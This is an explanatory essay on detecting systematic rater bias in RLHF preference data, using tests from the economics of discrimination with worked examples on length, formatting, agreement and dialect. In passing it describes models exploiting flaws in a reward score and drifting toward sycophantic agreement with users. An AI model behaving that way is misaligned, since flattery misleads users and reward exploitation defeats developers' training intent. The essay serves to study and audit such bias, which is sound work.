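# Detecting Systematic Bias in Human Feedback with Tests from the Economics of Discrimination

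## How human comparisons train a model, and what bias in them means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments. A person reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Developers gather many thousands of these judgments and adjust the model until it tends to write the sort of response people picked. The people who judge are called raters or annotators, and the records of their choices are called preference data.

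Raters make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are systematic. If raters reward length for its own sake, a model trained on their choices can learn to write at length. This bias is hard to detect because longer answers are sometimes also better, so counting how often they win does not show whether raters are rewarding length or quality. Economists who study discrimination face the same problem. A bank that lends to fewer applicants from one ethnic group may hold that group to a stricter standard, or the group's applicants may on average be worse credit risks. Economists have spent decades building statistical tests to distinguish these explanations, and an analyst can run versions of those tests on preference data.

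### From the rater's screen to the trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides the process into three steps. Developers first use example answers to teach a language model to answer questions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a separate reward model, which takes a request and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, that estimates how well people would like the response. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

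In the lecture slides *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different AI model, and asks which is better. A rater answers this kind of question by clicking a point on a scale. In its early work, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint for a tie. Training then used only which response the rater preferred and discarded how strongly they preferred it. The rater's view of the goldfish poems ends up as a record of the request, the chosen response and the rejected one.

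Training combines this record with many others. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that set the pattern for later work. The team hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per request, over about 33,000 requests. They trained a reward model on the pairs, then trained GPT-3 to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. They also added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a model trained hard enough on a flawed score ends up exploiting the flaws.

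A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses. The Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the logistic function of the difference r(A) − r(B). Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing, and equal rewards give a chance of one half. Suppose the reward model gives the first goldfish poem 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the first poem is 1/1.45, or 69%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the chance it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater picks the first poem and 1.17 if the rater picks the other, and the larger penalty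 leads to a larger adjustment.

The formula can also be used in reverse to infer rewards from choices, and this direction matters more for studying bias. If raters pick A with frequency p, the reward gap that fits their choices is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A response that wins 69% of the time gets a reward lead of 0.8, whether raters chose it for its accuracy, its length or any other reason.

### Random error and systematic error

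Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed about 73% of the time. In any such project, some of the disagreement comes from fatigue and misplaced clicks, and some from pairs in which neither response is clearly better. Developers can tolerate much of this disagreement because errors in opposite directions cancel as labels accumulate, but collecting more labels doesn't remove errors that tend to go in the same direction.

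In an invented example, raters are told to pick the more accurate response, and they compare pairs in which a long and a short answer are equally accurate. The long answer should win half the time. One set of raters makes only random errors, while another slightly favours long answers, which win 53% of the time. The table gives the range that would contain the long answer's observed win rate in 95 out of 100 samples, assuming independent labels.

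| Labels collected | Random error only | Random error plus a three-point lean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 43% to 63% |
| 10,000 | 49% to 51% | 52% to 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 49.9% to 50.1% | 52.9% to 53.1% |

A sample of 100 labels is too small to distinguish the two sets of raters. Collecting a million labels makes the estimate from the leaning raters extremely precise but leaves it three points off.

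*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how a lean of this size might arise from raters who work under prolonged strain. If a fifth of the labels come from raters whose strain raises their chance of picking one kind of response by 15 percentage points, the overall rate moves by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.12 between responses that deserve the same score. These values are illustrative, and the effect is a hypothesis that nobody has measured, but the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the lean. A gap of 0.12 is small for a single pair, but it recurs across every pair of that kind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that later training can magnify such small errors in the reward.

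Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters often work in clusters, for the same contractor and on the same material, so their errors may be correlated. With clusters of 200 people and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. Adding raters therefore reduces random error much more slowly than it would if their errors were independent, and it does not reduce the three-point lean at all.

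Careless clicking shrinks the differences in reward between responses, but if it affects all pairs equally, it does not reverse any preference or train the model to favor one kind of response over another. Suppose a fifth of all labels are coin flips. A response that attentive raters would choose 70% of the time now wins 66% of the time, and its lead in reward falls from 0.85 to 0.66. Collecting more labels will not restore the lost margin.

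Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while data from AI judges, which are far cheaper and now do much of the comparing, is the reverse. "Low" here is relative to AI judges. Lambert's textbook also warns that the opening words of a response can sway raters disproportionately, and that length, formatting and flattery can too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets ran in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and it shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Close votes could explain some of the reversals, but errors that cancel out are unlikely to shift the averages that much unless very few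 people rated each prompt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, treats this bias as an open research problem. *Cognitive Science*, a page of AISI's research agenda, opens with "systematic human error" and lists reasons to expect it: limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, lists the topic among the research it wants to fund. Several of the remedies AISI proposes for study change how developers gather judgments, such as pooling several raters, giving more weight to confident ones, or letting raters talk before they decide. Pooling works well against independent mistakes, but if all the raters favour longer answers, the pooled verdict will too, so somebody has to test whether they do.

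### Bias as departure from a standard

A pattern of choices is biased if it departs from some standard, so the standard must be stated before anyone can test for bias. If raters are asked to pick the more accurate response, a rater who picks a long response over a more accurate short one makes an error. Raters are biased towards length if they make that error more readily than the opposite one, picking a short response over a more accurate long one. If they were instead asked to pick the response they would rather read, the same choices would not be errors.

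The goldfish poems have no standard to be judged against. According to Lambert's slides, developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. If raters choose the poem with the tidier rhymes nine times in ten, we can report that they like tidy rhymes, but without a standard, no observation could show whether they are biased towards them.

Real projects sometimes use more than one standard. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater who prefers a response that complies with a dangerous request over one that declines has followed the training instructions but broken the evaluation instructions. Whether these raters are biased towards compliance therefore depends on which instructions the analyst uses as the standard.

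AISI's statement of the problem sets a general standard by assuming that every output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if the rater cannot see it at the time. This assumption is easy to accept for computer code, which either runs or fails, and harder for poems. Where raters and developers hold different values, the choice of standard is in dispute. AISI also assumes that the model knows more about the task than the rater does, which is when a rater has most reason to rely on surface features such as a confident tone.

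Even when people agree on a standard, they can mean different things when they complain that raters are biased. One complaint is that raters as a group favour a kind of response. The best-known example is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures which response raters tend to prefer in pairs where only one endorses the user's stated view. Because a sycophantic preference depends on the user's view, it can favour opposite sides of the same issue, such as an answer supporting rent control for a user who supports it and an answer opposing it for one who doesn't. A dataset with a perfect balance of political opinions can therefore still train a reward model to favour agreement.

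Another complaint is that some raters judge differently from others. Research reviewed by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk has found that people's beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic. Ouyang and colleagues checked for differences between raters by dividing them into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the groups they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices in the group left out, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people. This is reassuring about differences between raters, but it doesn't show whether they share a bias, since raters who all chose the longer answer every time would agree perfectly.

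Bias is closest to discrimination in the ordinary sense when it affects the people whom responses describe. For example, raters might prefer a less warm reference letter when the candidate's name is foreign, which wrongs the candidate directly. Raters might also favour a kind of response, such as long answers. Answers have no claim to fair treatment, and the harm from favouring them falls on whoever later relies on the model. The economists' tests are most useful for this second kind of bias, because a preference that raters share passes straight into the reward model, and checks on agreement between raters will miss it.

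### The economists' setting

The tests all start from a gatekeeper who says yes or no. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) use a loan officer whose applicants belong to one of two groups. The officer estimates each applicant's chance of repayment from what is known about them, and grants the loan if that chance reaches a certain level, called the decision threshold. Later the borrower repays or defaults. Following the economist Gary Becker, Gaebler and Goel define discrimination as applying different thresholds to the two groups. If the officer lends to one group at a 50% chance of repayment and to the other only at 60%, an applicant with a 55% chance gets the loan only if they belong to the first group. Under this definition, the two groups may receive loans at very different rates without discrimination, as long as the officer applies the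 same threshold to both.

Police searches have the same structure, and *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) examines them in 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. A search counts as successful if the officer finds contraband. Unlike a loan, a search is a burden, so the group facing the *lower* threshold is the one discriminated against.

| | Lending | Police searches | Preference data |
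|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Loan officer | Police officer | Rater |
| Group | Applicants of different races | Drivers of different races | Kinds of response, such as long and short |
| Decision | Grant or refuse the loan | Search or let go | Choose or reject the response |
| Threshold | Lowest chance of repayment at which the officer lends | Lowest chance of contraband at which the officer searches | Lowest chance of being the more accurate response at which the rater chooses it |
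| Outcome | Repayment or default | Contraband or nothing | Whether the chosen response really was the more accurate |

The last column matches less closely than the others, because a bank can approve both of two applicants, whereas a rater who chooses one response rejects the other. Leniency towards one kind of response therefore means strictness towards the other. Suppose a pair has one long and one short response, and one of them is more accurate. A rater who chooses the long one as soon as it has a 40% chance of being more accurate will choose the short one only when its chance exceeds 60%. The forced choice also gives the analyst a benchmark. A rater who follows the instruction to pick the more accurate response, and for whom a mistake in either direction is equally bad, should switch at exactly 50%. Nobody outside the bank knows the right threshold for a loan, so economists can only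 compare one group's threshold with the other's.

The threshold is hidden in all three columns because the records contain the decision but not the estimate behind it. A bank does eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, and an officer who searches a car learns the result within minutes. But a rater moves on to the next pair after choosing, so the outcome row stays empty for raters unless someone goes back to check which response was more accurate.

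## Comparing how often different kinds of response win

Suppose a bank approves 70% of loan applications from one group and 55% from another. The simplest benchmark test compares those two rates. Because the applicants' finances may also differ, analysts usually adjust for what they can measure, such as credit score, income and savings. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, note that researchers have used this approach in hundreds of studies in fields from education to medicine.

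The raw test applies to preference data with little change. An analyst takes every pair with one long and one short response and counts how often the long one wins. A win rate that differs from 50% indicates bias only if long and short responses are equally good on average. Usually nobody knows whether they are, so the analyst needs to adjust here too.

### A regression for preference data

The usual tool is a logistic regression, which estimates how several differences between A and B jointly change the odds that a rater chooses A:

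log(P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)) = α + β₁ΔLength + β₂ΔFormat + β₃ΔAgreement + β₄ΔQuality

ΔLength is the length of A minus the length of B, in hundreds of words. ΔFormat is 1 if only A uses headings or lists, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. ΔAgreement is coded the same way for whether a response endorses the user's stated view. ΔQuality is the difference in a quality score, for example from experts who grade accuracy on a five-point scale. The equation is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward written as a weighted sum of features. Each coefficient is therefore how much one more unit of a feature adds to the reward implied by raters' choices, with the other listed differences held fixed.

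The table gives invented coefficients and the win rate each would produce between two responses that differ in nothing else.

| Term | Coefficient | Win rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.05 | 51% | A slight lean towards whichever response appears as A |
| Length | 0.30 | 57% | The pull of 100 extra words |
| Format | 0.40 | 60% | The pull of headings or lists |
| Agreement | 0.25 | 56% | The pull of endorsing the user's view |
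| Quality | 0.80 | 69% | The pull of one extra point of quality |

The ratio of two coefficients shows how much of one feature raters will give up for another. Here 300 extra words add 0.9 to the reward and a point of quality adds 0.8, so a response 300 words longer and one point worse wins slightly more than half the time. If the quality score captured everything the raters were told to reward, which is very hard to achieve, any nonzero coefficient on length, format or agreement would measure bias.

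In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) ran regressions of this kind on seven preference datasets. They trained a small neural network to describe the differences between paired responses using 32 features, rather than choosing the features beforehand. About four of the features apply to any one pair. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed the win rate, holding the difference in length constant. The method can find a preference only where paired responses differ, so if both responses in every pair are formal, it can't detect whether raters like formality.

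These regressions include no quality score, and Movva and colleagues caution that the features they found may not be what caused the choices.

### Adjusting for too little and for too much

Omitted-variable bias arises when the analyst leaves out a factor that affects decisions and differs between the groups. Jung and colleagues give the example of loan officers who consider payment history. If payment history is correlated with race and the analyst has no record of it, the analyst can wrongly infer discrimination from the regression.

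Completeness can likewise make raters appear to favor length. Suppose developers ask raters to pick the more complete response, and raters do so correctly 80% of the time, ignoring length. In 1,000 pairs of a long and a short response, the long one is more complete in 700. It wins 560 of those 700 pairs and 60 of the other 300, or 62% overall. A regression on length alone gives long responses a reward lead of 0.49. When the analyst adds a variable for which response is more complete, the length coefficient drops to zero.

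Movva and colleagues found what looks like a real case of omitted-variable bias in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. Responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than others. Three-quarters of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the gap. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what users had asked, so the omitted variable was relevance.

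Sometimes a single feature combines two things an analyst wants to separate. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear model to preferences from Reddit and reports a coefficient of 0.17 for the feature "is longer and more detailed". An analyst can't tell from this coefficient whether readers rewarded the length or the detail.

The opposite mistake is included-variable bias, a term that Jung and colleagues take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company considered only employees with a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have compared Black and white employees with the same schooling, which would have shrunk the racial gap even though the employees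 were challenging the diploma rule itself.

In preference data, the quality score is the variable most likely to cause this problem. Suppose that in each of another 1,000 pairs, the long and short responses are equally complete. A separate panel scores overall quality, and because it likes length, it scores the long response higher in 700 pairs. The raters under test have the same taste, and their choices match the panel's scores 80% of the time. The long response again wins 620 times, and the regression again gives length a coefficient of zero. The numbers are the same as in the completeness example, but here the raters favor length by 12 percentage points, and adjusting for the quality score hides this.

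The regression's output doesn't distinguish these two situations, so the analyst has to know where the quality score came from. A reward model trained on choices that favour length will favour length too, which is a risk of using its score to avoid paying for expensive expert grades.

Many variables are hard to classify. Jung and colleagues mention postcodes, which can stand in for race but can also carry legitimate information about a loan. Formatting is hard to classify too, because headings make a good long answer easier to use but also make a poor one look better organised than it is. Jung and colleagues' solution, risk-adjusted regression, adjusts only for each case's estimated chance of turning out well, which requires data on outcomes.

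### Identical résumés and edited responses

Researchers can avoid having to choose control variables by running an experiment. In a correspondence study, they send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. They chose the names from birth records and surveyed people on the street to check that they associated each name with the intended race.

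Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Better credentials also helped applicants with white names more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5% for weaker résumés to 10.8% for stronger ones, while the rate for African-American names rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the names were assigned at random, the two sets of résumés were equally good on average, even in respects nobody recorded.

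Employers might still have been reacting to the social class they inferred from a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relationship.

Earlier researchers had sent trained actors to job interviews in pairs matched on height, dress and manner. Critics objected that two people always differ in other ways an employer might notice. Résumés avoid that objection because researchers can send the same one under different names.

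For preference data, the equivalent is a pair of responses, one edited to differ from the other in a single feature. If the edit leaves quality unchanged, raters who follow their instructions should pick each version half the time. Such an edit is hard to make, because most features of a text are harder to change in isolation than the name on a résumé. Lengthening an answer with empty phrases wastes the reader's time, while lengthening it with facts makes it more complete. Changing an answer to agree with a user who is wrong makes it less accurate. Like the trained actor, an edited response can therefore differ from its partner in more than the feature under study.

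Expressed confidence may be the hardest feature to isolate, because whether a hedge improves an answer depends on whether the answer is right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. Deleting those hedges to create a "confident" version would therefore remove useful information.

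Dialect is closer to the name on a résumé, since a writer can express the same content in either of two dialects. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) checked this with a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Tweets in African American English and their standard-English rewrites scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But software that converts text into a dialect can produce stilted writing. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used such a converter in *Rejected Dialects*. Linguistics students who speak African American English had rated it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A preference against the converted text could therefore be a reaction to awkward writing rather than to dialect.

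### What people and models chose in edited pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features with pairs of edited answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to contain more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that both texts in a pair had been machine-edited. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three general-purpose AI models also acted as judges.

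People chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. The human figure comes from only the 89 pairs where the judges reached a clear majority, but its 95% range, roughly 24% to 44%, is still below half. People chose the jargon-heavy version 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. Both groups strongly preferred lists, which the reward models chose 89.5% of the time and people about as often. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while the general-purpose models chose it in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

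The result for length is hard to interpret because longer answers can also differ in content and style. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short answer gives three benefits of exercise in ten words. The long one adds jogging, a recommended 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol in one heavy sentence. People may have chosen it for the extra facts or rejected it for the prose. The comparison between people and models is more secure because both judged the same texts. These reward models favored the longer versions more than people did, whatever the reason.

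Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection used to train the reward models. When only one response was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Most of these choices probably weren't made by people, although Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to human annotators. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that people labelled 13,930 of the collection's 81,973 pairs, or 17%, while a reward model called ArmoRM labelled 59,539 and GPT-4 labelled 8,504. Even among the pairs credited to people, nearly half started as judgments about whether a request was harmful and whether the response refused it, which the Skywork team converted into preferences by rule. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection,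 whose mix may differ somewhat.

The 65.5% figure therefore mainly describes the preferences of AI judges. It could help explain how one model's preferences pass to another, but it is poor evidence of bias in human raters.

Datasets in which people made the choices give better evidence about people. On LMArena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points with length held constant. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. People's preference for lists appears in both ordinary preference data and edited pairs, so it is the best supported of the gaps discussed here. Whether it is a bias depends on whether the lists helped the people who chose them.

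### Agreement, dialect and confidence

The evidence on agreement with the user is mixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, in which responses matching a user's views were more likely to win. The even split in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies tested different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without overdoing it. Raters may be indifferent to compliments and still prefer an answer that agrees with their own conclusion.

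Either kind of gap matters for training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that, to a first approximation, a model drifts towards agreement when agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than the rest. Because this condition involves only averages, the drift can occur even if raters were rewarding something else that tends to accompany agreement.

Most of the recent measurements on dialect concern reward models. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on matched texts in African American English and mainstream English. With machine-converted text, all 17 scored the mainstream version higher. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African American English. Neither set of results is conclusive, because the human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no request attached, which is not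 what reward models normally score. Yang's results were also mixed. The reward models in that study scored isolated words specific to African American English above their standard-English counterparts, but gave lower scores to full passages of reasoning in the dialect, by an amount that varied with the task and the model.

Even a consistent gap among human raters would need careful interpretation. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) surveyed Black Americans and found that they strongly preferred mainstream English from AI tools in formal settings but were much more open to dialect in casual ones. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that used African American English did no better than standard-English ones even among people who speak the dialect, although participants judged other people's conversations rather than their own. A rater who marks down dialect in a business letter may therefore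 be applying a standard that many speakers of the dialect share.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reward models score plain statements above emphatic ones and give negative rewards to hedged ones, and takes this as a sign that human preference data are biased against uncertainty. The inference is plausible, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows how far a reward model's scores can depart from people's preferences. In the human data that Movva and colleagues analysed, the effect of expressing confidence depends on the setting. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, and a definitive answer raised it by 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, where many conversations concern contested topics such as abortion and religion, asserting a definitive opinion lowered the win rate by 8 points. A simple liking for confidence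 would not produce that pattern, but it might arise if raters wanted firm answers to practical questions and some balance on moral ones.

### Why a gap is not yet a bias

Researchers can also compare rates between groups of raters. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) used about 136,000 labels to count how often raters with a given characteristic judged a post more or less hateful than other raters did. They deliberately did not compare the labels with a correct answer, so their method can show that two groups disagree but not which group, if either, is wrong.

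The same limit applies to comparing kinds of response. The table shows three invented sets of raters, each of which chooses the long response in 620 of 1,000 pairs. "Better" means better according to the raters' instructions.

| | Lean towards length | No lean | Lean against length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the long response is better | 500 | 700 | 800 |
| Long response wins among these | 370 (74%) | 560 (80%) | 600 (75%) |
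| Pairs where the short response is better | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Long response wins among these | 250 (50%) | 60 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| Total wins for the long response | 620 | 620 | 620 |

In the left-hand column, raters pass over a better short response half the time and a better long one only 26% of the time, so they are biased toward length. In the right-hand column, they pass over a better long response 25% of the time and a better short one only 10% of the time, so they are biased against length even though long responses win most of their comparisons. A 50% win rate would be just as ambiguous, since long responses might have deserved to win far more often.

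To tell these raters apart, someone has to find out which response was actually better, at least in a sample of pairs. Economists often have that kind of information only for favourable decisions, such as the loans a bank granted. The outcome test compares how well those decisions turned out in each group.

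## The outcome test and the inframarginality problem

In the early 1990s, researchers tested US banks for discrimination by comparing how often they approved white and minority applicants with similar incomes and credit records. Becker (1993) argued in *Nobel Lecture* that this was the wrong procedure and that they should compare how profitable the approved loans were. A bank that discriminates against minority applicants rejects some who would have been slightly profitable, while accepting white applicants with the same prospects. It should therefore earn more per loan, on average, from minority borrowers than from white borrowers.

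Researchers who use this test usually compare repayment rates, which are easier to obtain than profits. Repayment rates can mislead if the loans have different terms. For example, a bank that charges minority borrowers more interest can earn more from them even when both groups repay equally often.

### Becker's argument step by step

For a loan officer who either approves or refuses each application, the argument runs as follows.

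1. The officer estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the estimates are accurate. Of the applicants to whom the officer gives a 60% chance, 60% would repay.
2. The officer lends to everyone whose chance reaches the threshold for their group.
3. An officer who discriminates against a group sets a higher threshold for it.
4. The riskiest borrowers the officer accepts from that group are therefore safer than the riskiest borrowers from the other group.
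5. So the group's borrowers as a whole repay more often.

Write R for the officer's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying, G for the applicant's group, and t_g for the threshold the officer applies to group g. The two rates an analyst can observe are

decision rate of group g = P(R ≥ t_g, given G = g)

outcome rate of group g = E(R, given R ≥ t_g and G = g)

The decision rate, which a benchmark test compares across groups, is the share of a group's applicants who get loans. The outcome rate is the average chance of repayment among those who got loans. If the officer's estimates are accurate, the outcome rate equals the share who repay. Suppose that in both groups applicants' chances of repayment are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that the officer requires a chance of at least 50% from one group and at least 60% from the other. The first group's borrowers repay 75% of the time and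 the second group's 80%, so the group held to the stricter threshold has the higher repayment rate.

The test is attractive because the analyst needs to know only the group, the decision and the result. Payment history, which can bias a regression when it is omitted, doesn't have to be observed because its effect is already included in R.

Becker's proposal met resistance at the time. *Defaults, Denials, and Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, argues that default rates leave out the applications that matter most, the ones banks refused. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This gap is easier to fill in preference data, because both responses still exist after the rater has chosen. Working out which response was better shows whether the rater was right, whichever one the rater picked.

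### The outcome test on pairs

Suppose each pair contains a longer and a shorter response, and exactly one of them is better according to the raters' instructions. Let m be the probability that the longer response is better, given what the rater can see. The rater picks the longer response when m is at least a threshold t, and the shorter one otherwise.

A neutral rater has a threshold of t = 0.5. A rater with a lower threshold favours length, and one with a higher threshold favours brevity. Lending has no such standard, because a bank's sensible threshold depends on its interest rates and costs.

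In an invented example, m is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rater slightly favours length, with t = 0.4. The rater chooses the longer response when m is above 0.4, which happens in 60% of pairs. The average of m in those pairs is 0.7, so the rater is right in 70% of them. The rater chooses the shorter response when m is below 0.4. The average of m in those pairs is 0.2, so the rater is right in 80% of them. An analyst who graded the pairs would find that the rater was right less often when choosing the longer response, and would infer that the rater accepted longer responses too easily.

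The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Threshold t | Longer response wins | Right when choosing the longer | Right when choosing the shorter | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 65% | 85% | 71% |

The bias has little effect on overall accuracy. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the rater's choice only in the tenth of pairs where m lies between those values. In those pairs the rater is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, which lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point. With m spread evenly, accuracy is 0.75 − (t − 0.5)², so small departures from neutrality barely reduce it. The gap between the two outcome rates is 0.5 − t, so it grows in proportion to the bias.

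An audit needs far less grading to detect the ten-point gap than the one-point drop in accuracy. With about 600 graded pairs, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the drop would take about 15,000 pairs. It would also require knowing that a neutral rater would have scored 75%, which an analyst wouldn't know in a real audit.

Treating 0.5 as neutral assumes that raters apply a single criterion. Suppose the instructions ask for both accuracy and clarity. A rater might reasonably pick the longer of two answers because it is much clearer, even if it has only a 40% chance of being the more accurate one. An analyst who graded only accuracy would mistake this choice for a taste for length.

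It also assumes that mistakes in the two directions are equally costly. Write c_long for the cost of wrongly choosing the longer response and c_short for the cost of wrongly choosing the shorter one. The rater who minimises the expected cost picks the longer response when m is at least

t = c_long / (c_long + c_short)

If wrongly choosing the shorter response does one and a half times as much harm as wrongly choosing the longer one, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. This could be true for medical questions if shorter answers usually go wrong by leaving out a warning and longer ones by padding. The rater in the worked example would then be doing what a careful developer wants.

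The test's remaining requirement is that raters' estimates be accurate, as the first step of Becker's argument assumes. A rater who sincerely believes m is 0.5 when it is really 0.4 makes the same choices as one who knows it is 0.4 but likes long answers, so their outcome rates are identical.

### Why averages can mislead

Becker's fifth step moves from the riskiest borrowers a bank accepts to all its borrowers. A threshold directly constrains only the marginal cases, those right at the threshold. Most approved cases are above it, and economists call these *inframarginal*. How far above it they are depends on the applicants as well as the threshold.

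Suppose raters judge answers one at a time and approve any answer that looks at least 50% likely to be correct. Mathematics answers are easy to judge, so half of them look 90% likely to be correct and the other half 10%. History answers are harder to judge, so half look 60% likely to be correct and the other half 40%. If the raters' estimates are accurate, they approve half the answers in each subject, and the approved answers are correct 90% of the time in mathematics and 60% of the time in history. The raters applied the same threshold to both subjects, but an outcome test would suggest that they held mathematics to a much stricter standard.

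The data would be the same if the raters did have a double standard. Suppose they approved mathematics answers with at least a 15% chance of being correct, but required at least a 59% chance for history answers. No decision would change, because no answer's chance of being correct falls between the old and new thresholds. The outcome test would still suggest that mathematics faces the stricter standard, even though the standard for history is now much stricter.

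The same problem arises when probabilities vary smoothly, as they do in real cases. Gaebler and Goel draw overlapping distributions of repayment probability for two groups and apply a 50% threshold to both. Borrowers above the threshold repay 71% of the time in one group and 64% in the other.

In pairwise comparisons, inframarginality arises whenever one kind of response deserves to win more often or its wins are more obvious. The three hypothetical sets of raters from the end of the previous section, each of which chose the longer response in 620 of 1,000 pairs, illustrate this.

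| | More errors favour length | Errors equally likely either way | More errors favour brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer response is better | 500 | 700 | 800 |
| Right when choosing the longer | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Right when choosing the shorter | 66% | 63% | 47% |
| Possible values of t | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.97 |

The raters in the middle column passed over the better response 20% of the time, whether it was the longer or the shorter of the pair. They were right 90% of the time when they chose the longer response and 63% of the time when they chose the shorter one. An analyst who compared only those two rates would conclude that the raters were stricter with long responses. The rates differ because the longer response was better in 70% of the pairs, so choosing it was more likely to be right.

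The last row follows from an inequality that holds despite inframarginality. Raters choose the longer response only when m is at least t, so the average of m over those choices is also at least t. That average is the share of those choices that were right, so t cannot be higher than this share. By the same reasoning, t cannot be lower than the share of choices of the shorter response that were wrong.

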